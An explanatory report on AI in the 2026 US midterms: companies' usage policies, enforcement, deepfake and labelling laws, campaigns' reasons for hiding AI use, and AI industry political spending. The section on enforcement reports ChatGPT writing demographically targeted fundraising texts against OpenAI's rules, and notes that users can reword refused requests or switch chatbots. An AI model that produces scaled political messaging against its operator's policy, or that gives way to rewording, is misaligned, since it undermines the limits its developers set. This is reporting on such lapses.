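OpenAI has the strictest rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026) ban "political campaigning", lobbying and election interference. Taken literally, the ban on campaigning would rule out much of what a campaign might want from ChatGPT, but an OpenAI help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines the term more narrowly, as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign therefore doesn't break the rules just by paying for a ChatGPT account. Bernard (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that the formal ban did not match the company's more permissive public statement.

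OpenAI lets a speechwriter use ChatGPT to improve the ending of a speech on childcare, because the candidate will deliver the speech in person. It does not let a colleague then use ChatGPT to turn the speech into an email to 50,000 supporters. It also forbids asking for separate versions for parents, teachers and pensioners, even if the colleague checks each one before sending it.

The ban on chatbots that talk to voters matters more to texting companies than to campaigns. A company like Convos could not build its service on OpenAI's models unless OpenAI made an exception, which it sometimes does for specific partners. The rules apply to all users, so a campaign cannot avoid them by having a consultant do the work.

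Anthropic once had a similar ban. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) told users that they could not use Claude for political campaigning or lobbying. The company lifted the general ban on 15 September 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had found the ban an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. The company still banned deceptive uses and "voter and campaign targeting". In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, Anthropic counted "creating campaign content" among the legitimate requests that Claude should help with.

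This change may be one reason Claude became so much more popular with political consultants between the 2025 and 2026 AAPC surveys. Claude also improved and became better known over that period, so the rule change probably explains only part of the rise. Because the change applied equally to both parties, it cannot by itself explain why more Democrats than Republicans paid for Claude.

Anthropic changed its *Usage Policy* again on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The section on elections no longer mentions voter targeting. Anyone who runs a public chatbot on Claude must tell people they are talking to an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A texting company could comply by introducing its chatbot as a virtual assistant, as Defend Our Courts did in Wisconsin.

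Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and mainly concerns deception. A campaign can use Gemini to write a fundraising email without saying so, but may not deceive readers by claiming that a person wrote every word. The Democratic National Committee chose Gemini over ChatGPT, which therefore gives its staff more freedom to write to voters, although that was not the official reason.

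SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* asks users to "be a good human", obey the law and respect the company's guardrails. An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), also told them not to mislead people about the source of the AI's output and to disclose AI assistance where applicable. Bernard found in June that xAI had no clear election policies. Among smaller companies, ElevenLabs has rules on elections, and the search company Perplexity prohibits all campaign use.

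### How OpenAI has enforced its rules

OpenAI's best-known enforcement action came in January 2024, when it banned the start-up Delphi from its platform. Delphi had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, for a super PAC supporting his campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination. According to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers without an account that a company could close.

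Campaign emails written with ChatGPT are much harder to catch than Dean.Bot, which was easy to find because its makers wanted voters to use it. In 2023, OpenAI said it was developing software to flag requests for large amounts of campaign text. Months later, the Washington Post found that ChatGPT still readily wrote messages aimed at particular groups of voters, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The Mozilla Foundation made personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription.

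In September 2026 the Post published a count of OpenAI's political customers. According to Slashdot's account of the article, two of the 39 congressional candidates on the list declared that they had used their OpenAI subscriptions for advertising, which the company forbids. Another disclosed using AI to draft and personalise political messages or create synthetic media, but did not name the software.

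The two declarations are weak evidence of how many campaigns break OpenAI's rules. Campaigns describe a payment's purpose in only a few words in FEC reports, and a treasurer might write "advertising" because the digital advertising team used the account, even if the team only used it to summarise research. The other 37 candidates may have used ChatGPT for advertisements without declaring it, since "software" adequately describes the payment.

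The Post also tested ChatGPT. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote several fundraising texts aimed at a particular demographic group, apparently against OpenAI's rules. About a month later, it refused the same request. It also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate, then refused an identical request later the same day. OpenAI had published the same restrictions by June, so a change in the rules does not explain the different responses.

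These tests show that enforcement was unreliable, but the reporters made too few requests to measure how often ChatGPT refuses real campaigns. A staff member who gets a refusal can also reword the request or try another chatbot.

Part of the problem is that OpenAI's rule depends on what happens after the conversation. ChatGPT may be able to recognise a fundraising email, but the conversation usually doesn't show whether the user will send it to one relative or a million voters. OpenAI can look for other signs, such as one account requesting hundreds of similar messages or connecting the model to a mailing service. A small campaign that writes two emails a week would show few of these signs.

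Anthropic reports much better results from its own tests. It gave two Claude models 600 election-related requests, half harmful and half legitimate. One model responded appropriately every time and the other 99.8 percent of the time, which is about one mistake. These results are not comparable with the Post's because Anthropic chose the requests itself and its models did not have to refuse requests for ordinary campaign emails, which are the hard cases under OpenAI's rules.

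### Are OpenAI's rules arbitrary?

Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist, told the Post that the rules can seem arbitrary or contradictory. A campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education, but not to write a social media post promoting that policy. He thinks OpenAI should consult campaigns and political consultants more about its rules.

He has a point about the text itself. A candidate can read out a speech that ChatGPT helped write, and a video of it may reach a million people. Emailing the same paragraphs to 500 supporters could break the rules, even though the email is no more deceptive than the speech.

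OpenAI's reasons concern quantity more than deception. It says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. In 2024 it also said it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, had earlier told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools but that the company was trying to prevent "scaled use", according to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

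On this view, the speech is acceptable because a candidate can give only a limited number of speeches, while an AI system can write a different message to every voter in the country overnight. A company that waits for proof of harm before setting limits might have to act in the middle of an election.

The persuasion experiments give OpenAI good reason to be careful with chatbots that talk to voters. They give it less reason to forbid tailored emails, since in at least one experiment, customising the message made it no more persuasive.

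OpenAI's limits may keep its own products out of some campaign work, but they probably have little effect on how many AI-written messages voters receive. A campaign that cannot write its emails with ChatGPT can write them with Claude or Gemini for about the same price.

### Federal law

Federal law requires most political advertisements to name the committee that paid for them, but not to disclose how they were made. A television advertisement with an entirely synthetic crowd needs the same "paid for by" notice as one filmed at a real rally.

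In 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the FEC to make clear that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign advertisements. The commission considered writing a new rule but decided against it in September 2024. It instead issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads existing law. The commission said the ban applies whatever technology a person uses.

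The ban is narrow. Candidates and their staff may not fraudulently pretend to speak or act for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party, and no one may fraudulently claim to represent a candidate or party when asking for money. A Republican campaign would probably break the law if it sent voters an AI-generated recording in which the Democratic candidate seems to withdraw from the race, and disguised it as a message from the Democrat's own campaign. If it instead put a fake clip of the Democrat in an advertisement with its own name on it, it could argue that it never pretended to speak for the Democrat.

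Phone calls come under separate rules. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone services, ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under robocall law, so a campaign generally needs a person's consent before using one to call their mobile phone. This could soon become important. A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would in future phone voters to persuade them to support the party's candidates. The ruling does not cover written texts, on which campaigns have spent far more.

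Congress could go further by passing the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. OpenAI supports the bill in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Bernard notes that the bill does not appear to place any burden on the companies whose models produce the content, so OpenAI gives up little by supporting it.

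### State laws and the courts

Oregon's law is typical of those in states that chose labels over bans. Legislators from both parties passed it in 2024, and it requires campaigns to disclose when they have used AI to manipulate images. It took effect before that year's election but was not tested until 2026, according to OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster. On 15 May, four days before the state's primary, Mary Doyle, then a Democratic candidate for Congress, asked for an investigation into a set of videos.

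Voters may cast their ballots before officials can enforce these laws, because officials must first establish who made a video, whether AI altered it and whether the law covers it. States also often have few resources for this work, according to Slashdot.

The rules differ from state to state, but an online video can reach voters in all of them. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame these differing rules for the many advertisements that carry no disclosure. Rogelberg reports that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos had none. Some of these were probably legal, because they ran in states without a labelling law or used AI in ways the law did not cover.

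Federal candidates may also be able to avoid state labeling rules, because the Federal Election Campaign Act overrides state law on federal elections in many areas, including campaign spending and disclosure. A candidate for the US Senate could argue that a state cannot impose its own label on Senate advertisements. The state could answer that it is regulating deception, not campaign finance.

Some states go beyond requiring labels and ban some deepfakes. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. Such bans are more vulnerable in court than label requirements because the First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including much false speech.

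In 2024 California banned people from distributing certain deceptive AI content about candidates in the months around an election, and required parodies to carry a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law. He said the required label would have filled the whole screen of a video like Kohls's.

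Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. That month he also struck down a companion law that made large online platforms block or label deceptive election content. He based that decision on a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

A third California law is much narrower. It requires political committees to label their own advertisements if they used AI to generate or substantially alter the images, audio or video. It does not ban any advertisement or apply to a person who posts a joke online.

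A labeling law has a better chance of surviving in court. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, the requirement that advertisements name their sponsors. An AI label differs from a sponsor's name because it discloses how the advertisement was made and may lead viewers to distrust a true message. Courts could therefore uphold a label requirement for an advertisement that fakes a speech but reject it for one that only includes an AI-generated sunset.

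### What the laws leave out

A campaign could spend its whole AI budget on uses that it does not have to label. It could use ChatGPT to summarise polls, Claude to write code and DonorAtlas to find donors, and voters would never see the output. The candidate could also deliver a speech that a chatbot wrote. State laws on AI in advertisements do not treat any of these uses as deceptive media.

The state laws generally concern realistic images, audio and video, so a fundraising email written entirely by AI usually needs no label, even though voters see it. A video with one AI-generated scene may need one.

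The same gap applies to texting companies, which received most of the traceable money in the Guardian's count. A California law from 2019 bans using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is a person. But the law applies to websites, apps and social networks, so it probably does not cover ordinary text messages. In most places, whether a voter learns that an AI is answering depends on the campaign, the texting company and the policy of the company that supplied the model.

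### Why campaigns keep quiet

Wilson told the Post that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'" He said people mostly use it to write emails, advertising copy and scripts. OpenAI restricts the first two uses, so a campaign that talks openly about them may be admitting that it broke the company's rules.

A bigger reason is that voters dislike it. Studies have found that people are less likely to trust a message if they know AI generated it, according to Slashdot. A Pew Research Center poll reportedly found that more than 70 percent of people would think worse of a candidate who used AI to write speeches. The answers depend heavily on what people imagine. Someone who pictures a candidate reading out a chatbot's text may object much more than someone who pictures a speechwriter using it to shorten a draft.

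Polls may also overstate the effect on votes. A Republican who disapproves of AI speeches is unlikely to vote for a Democrat because of one. But a campaign gains nothing from testing this on its own candidate, and even a small loss would matter in a close race.

Campaigns also worry about falling behind. Katie Harbath of Anchor Change told the Post that not using AI in material for voters can be a huge disadvantage. She said some on the left now ask why they should hold back if the right does not. She compares AI with negative advertising, which voters say they dislike but politicians keep using because it works.

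Political consultants expect campaigns to leave AI-generated advertisements to super PACs as election day approaches, as they often do with their harshest attacks. The candidate can then benefit from an advertisement without having to defend it. The law forbids campaigns to arrange this with a super PAC, but a campaign can make fewer such advertisements itself and expect its allies to make more.

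### The cost of being honest

The case for disclosure is strongest where AI could mislead voters about what happened. If a video shows a candidate insulting veterans, voters need to know whether the candidate really did so. A label gives them that information as they watch, whereas a newspaper's correction may reach only a few of them days later. Election deepfakes have so far had little success in the US, and people have often debunked them quickly, but that may change as the technology improves.

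There is also a good case for telling voters when they are talking to a machine, because they may share more with a chatbot that seems to be a volunteer, or trust its claims more. Disclosure may do campaigns little harm if the anecdotes from Convos about people who like texting an AI are typical.

For ordinary emails, however, an AI label could cost a campaign more than AI saves. Suppose a fundraising email raises $10,000 and drafting it with AI saves $15 of a staff member's time. If the label reduced donations by 5 percent, a campaign that disclosed its AI use would lose $500 to save $15. It would do better to write the email by hand, and better still to use AI and hide it. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts campaigns that label their emails at a financial disadvantage to those that hide their AI use.

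A mandatory label would help only if officials could enforce it. If a campaign that left it off had a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 fine, it would lose $100 on average, much less than the $500 it would lose by complying. Officials would also find it very hard to prove that AI wrote an email, particularly after someone had edited it.

A broad rule could also make labels useless. So many consultants use AI every day that a label required on everything made with its help would soon appear on most campaign material. Voters would learn to ignore it, even on the few videos where it mattered. Campaigns have never had to tell voters which speeches a ghostwriter wrote, and it is hard to see why help from a chatbot should be different if the candidate endorses the words.

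Detection tools can reduce the penalty for honestly labeling AI images, because a campaign that expects others to find out has less to gain by leaving off the label. OpenAI adds an invisible watermark to images from ChatGPT and has previewed a public tool that checks for it. Journalists and opponents could then identify some AI images without relying on the campaign to disclose them. OpenAI acknowledges that such tools are not a complete solution, and a determined person can remove the signals.

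## How does the sum compare with other AI money in the election?

The Guardian found that committees had paid AI vendors $17 million since 2020. Campaigns and political groups spent about eleven times that amount showing AI-made advertisements in the 2026 cycle. AI companies, their executives and their investors gave political groups more than ten times that amount, though the groups had probably spent less than half of that money on candidates by late October. Even if committees had spent the whole $17 million in 2026, it would have equalled about 0.15 percent of that cycle's spending on political advertising.

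### How researchers count AI advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project began publishing its count in May 2026 and has updated it as the election approached. The last row of the table comes from Deck, who credits the journalism institute Poynter.

| Count | Advertisements | Airtime spending | No AI label | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | Not given | Not given |
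| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% of ads, 78% of spending | 80% of ads, 83% of spending |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 73% of ads | 81% of ads, 88% of spending |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | Not given | 90% |

The researchers find the advertisements by following news reports, searching for advertisements that carry an AI label, and looking for AI images. When a coder suspects an advertisement contains AI, the team has to confirm it before adding it to the list. AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, then provides an estimate of what the advertisement cost to show. The September count covered broadcast television, streaming television and online platforms.

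The Wesleyan Media Project acknowledges that this method misses many AI advertisements. A deepfake of a well-known candidate attracts reporters, but AI-generated clouds behind a farmhouse may go unnoticed. The share of AI advertisements without a label is probably higher than 73 percent, because the researchers search for labels, among other things, which makes labeled advertisements easier to find.

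Part of the growth since May may come from a wider search. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) describes a search that involved following the news, looking for labels and watching for deepfakes. By September, the project's researchers were also watching for other AI visuals. They called the May count a new line of analysis, so they may have searched less thoroughly for AI in the 2024 cycle, when they found less than $50,000 of spending. But even if they missed 90 percent of the spending, the 2024 total would still have been less than $500,000.

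Deck describes the 90 percent in the final row as the share of advertisements that came from Republican-affiliated groups, but it is more likely to be the Republican share of spending, which was already 88 percent, unless Poynter drew on a different list. Republicans had about 178 of the 220 advertisements in October, so they would have needed another 200, with none from anyone else, to reach 90 percent. That would have nearly doubled the list in about three weeks, while spending rose by only a third.

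### Why Republicans lead in advertisements

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Democrats paid for 12 percent of the AI advertisements in the October count. Democrats still account for most of the traceable payments to AI vendors because they spent heavily on texting, which the Wesleyan count leaves out.

Republican candidates did benefit from more Senate advertising overall between 28 September and 11 October, with $267 million compared with $196 million for Democrats, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). But that was 58 percent of the total, far less than their 88 percent share of AI advertising.

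Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, told Rogelberg that Republicans use AI more because their party views it more favourably. Campaigns are slow to adopt new technology when they fear their own voters will object, and Trump and other Republican leaders have supported building AI infrastructure. This is plausible, but the method of counting may exaggerate the gap. If Republicans mostly make deepfakes of their opponents and Democrats mostly use AI to replace stock footage, researchers will find a larger share of the Republican advertisements.

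One of the best-known AI campaign videos, from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, showed an AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico said such videos were "lying about a candidate in this race". Paxton also posted the video on X, where it could reach people without paid airtime. His campaign spent almost nothing on advertising between 8 and 27 September, when outside groups paid for most of the ads in the race.

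### How a cheap tool leads to a large bill

Suppose an agency makes a 30-second advertisement with a video generator that costs $30 a month. The agency charges the campaign $10,000 for production, and the campaign pays $600,000 to show the advertisement. The Guardian's search for AI vendors would find none of this spending, while the Wesleyan researchers would count the full $600,000 if they noticed that the advertisement used AI.

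The $600,000 figure is realistic, since the average advertisement on the list had cost about $623,000 to show by October. That is around 200 times what federal committees reported paying Midjourney and ElevenLabs combined.

The airtime figure is therefore a poor measure of spending on AI, although Rogelberg calls AI in political advertisements a "nine-figure budget line". The figure includes the full cost of airing an advertisement in which AI supplied only a picture of a handshake.

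Production savings would better show how AI changed campaign budgets. If AI saved $20,000 on each of the 220 advertisements, campaigns would have saved $4.4 million, about 3 percent of the airtime cost. Nobody seems to have published an estimate based on production bills. Some campaigns may also have used AI to make more versions of an advertisement instead of spending less.

The $17 million and the $187 million hardly overlap, so both can be right.

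### What the AI industry gave

Two rival networks dominate the industry's election spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, opposes rules that it thinks would constrain AI innovation. According to Koltai, its network has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The other network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Anthropic has given the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, $40 million, twice its initial donation.

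Together these gifts come to $165 million, most of the more than $180 million that the Campaign Legal Center counted in September. That total measures donations, which super PACs can hold for years before spending them. Other published totals are much smaller because they measure spending, cover different dates or include different groups.

| Source | What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from the AI industry to super PACs and dark money groups | Over $180 million |
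| Koltai | Gifts to Leading the Future's network | $125 million |
| Koltai | Payments by Leading the Future, including transfers to its own super PACs | About $52 million |
| OpenSecrets | Spending by AI-focused super PACs on congressional races, to mid-July | $43.3 million |
| The Intercept | Spending by both networks in the primaries | $50.7 million |
| Newsweek | Direct spending on candidates by pro-AI groups | Over $29 million |
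| Newsweek | Direct spending on candidates by AI-sceptical groups | $21 million |

WYSU (2026) reported the figure from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. The Intercept's figure comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and Newsweek's comes from Rouhandeh.

### Following the money through the networks

Transfers make it easy to count the same dollar twice. Of the $52 million that Leading the Future had paid out, $20 million went to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, its Republican counterpart. If Think Big then spends its $20 million on advertisements, it and Leading the Future each report a $20 million disbursement. The two disbursements add up to $40 million, for only $20 million of advertising.

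Public First has a similar structure, but some of its money passes through an additional group. Public First Action gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to Public First PAC. Public First PAC gave $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values, more than the $1 million it received from Public First Action, so it must have had other donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

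Anthropic requires that its gifts to Public First Action not pay for election work, but the group has given its super PACs $24.3 million. If the group kept to the condition, that money came from other donors. Outsiders cannot check this, because a nonprofit of this kind need not disclose its donors. The condition may also make little difference, because a group that pays for its staff and educational work with Anthropic's gifts can spend more of its other donations on elections.

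In total, about $68 million had reached the four super PACs that the two networks use to back candidates of each party. That is well below what donors had given the networks, partly because Leading the Future's network had raised $73 million more than its main super PAC had paid out. Much of that $73 million may still be available for the 2028 elections, although reports covering the last days before the vote could show that less is left.

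### Why the spending totals differ

Newsweek's two figures add up to about $50 million, which is close to the Intercept's $50.7 million only by coincidence. The Intercept's figure covers just the primaries, whereas Newsweek used filings up to the third quarter for the whole cycle, so its total should be larger.

The likely reason is the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, where the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores. Newsweek reports that pro-AI groups spent $11 million on all Democrats, that AI-sceptical groups spent less than $1 million attacking Democrats, and that only two candidates, neither of them Bores, received more than $1 million in support from the sceptics. Newsweek's figures must therefore leave out at least $8 million of the spending on Bores, and perhaps all of it.

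Adding the full $21.3 million to Newsweek's total gives about $71 million, close to the $68 million that had reached the four super PACs. These checks are rough because Newsweek's total may include groups outside the two networks, but they suggest that the industry's groups had spent between $51 million and a little over $70 million on candidates by late October. The groups spent more on the Bores race alone than all federal committees in the Guardian's count had paid AI vendors in six years.

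"AI-sceptical" is also a misleading name for some of these groups, because it could suggest that the $21 million came from opponents of the AI industry. Newsweek counts outside support for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican in Texas, as sceptical money, but Koltai traces advertisements for him to Defending Our Values, part of the network that Anthropic helps to fund.

The groups spent much less freely after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI products they never asked for. Another possible reason is that a group seeking friendly legislators takes less risk by supporting candidates in safe seats, who will almost certainly be in the next Congress.

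Newsweek instead describes the same period as a late rush to save the industry's allies. Its main example is Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican who received $4.5 million from pro-AI groups. Both accounts could be right. The ratings that Sledge used may still have classed South Carolina as safely Republican, as it normally is, but a poll in late October showed Graham tied with her opponent at 48 percent.

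### Do the companies' allies support their customers?

Nobody appears to have tested whether Leading the Future is more likely to support campaigns that pay for ChatGPT, or whether Public First is more likely to support those that pay for Claude.

There are reasons to doubt a strong connection between a candidate's AI software and the super PACs that support them. Both networks support candidates of both parties, while Claude's customers are disproportionately Democrats. Newsweek reported that pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, so money from OpenAI's allies leans the same way as its customers, but that could happen without any such connection. It would also be strange for a super PAC to spend $1 million on a candidate because of a subscription costing a few hundred dollars, and most campaigns probably chose their chatbot before they knew which super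 PAC would help them.

A single case can reveal little. For example, Jobs and Democracy, part of the network that Anthropic funds, ran advertisements supporting Colin Allred, but the AI purchase that reporters found in his filings was from Otter.ai, which belongs to neither side.

A fairly simple way to test the idea would be to list every candidate whom either network supported, search their filings for payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, and count how often the chatbot matched the network. The analyst would have to compare candidates within each party, because party affiliation alone could otherwise produce matches.

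The result might still be unclear, because few candidates are likely to be on both lists. If 20 were, and half would match by chance, at least 15 would have to match to make luck an unlikely explanation. A real connection would also be harder to detect because small subscriptions are missing from the filings and consultants buy some of the software.

### How small is $17 million?

AdImpact's *Republicans Hold Aired Spend Advantage in Senate Battlegrounds* gives a projection of $11.6 billion in political advertising for the 2026 cycle, including state and local races. Koltai reports that spending had passed $11 billion by late October, a record, but attributes the spending to super PACs. The two figures are close, which suggests that the $11 billion covers all political advertisers, not just super PACs.

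| Kind of AI money | Amount | Compared with $11.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to AI vendors since 2020 | $17 million | 0.15% |
| Industry groups' direct spending on candidates | $51 million to $71 million | 0.4% to 0.6% |
| Airtime for AI-made advertisements | $187 million | 1.6% |

Only the airtime figure is a true share of advertising, since AI vendors mostly sell other things. The comparison also makes the $17 million look relatively larger than it is, because that sum covers four election cycles and the advertising total covers one. If a quarter of the money was spent in the 2026 cycle, AI vendors received about 37 cents for every $1,000 that campaigns and groups spent on advertising.

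Total spending by federal committees in the 2026 cycle would be a better denominator. It would leave out state races but include salaries, travel, postage and software. That total won't be complete until the final reports are filed, but advertising gives a good enough idea of the scale. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) put ad spending on House, Senate and governors' races at almost $3 billion by 9 August, before the most expensive months. The $17 million is about 0.6 percent of that.

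In the two weeks to 11 October, the two sides spent $463 million on advertising in the Senate races alone, or about $33 million a day. At that rate, they spent as much in roughly 12 hours as the Guardian found federal committees had paid AI vendors in six years.
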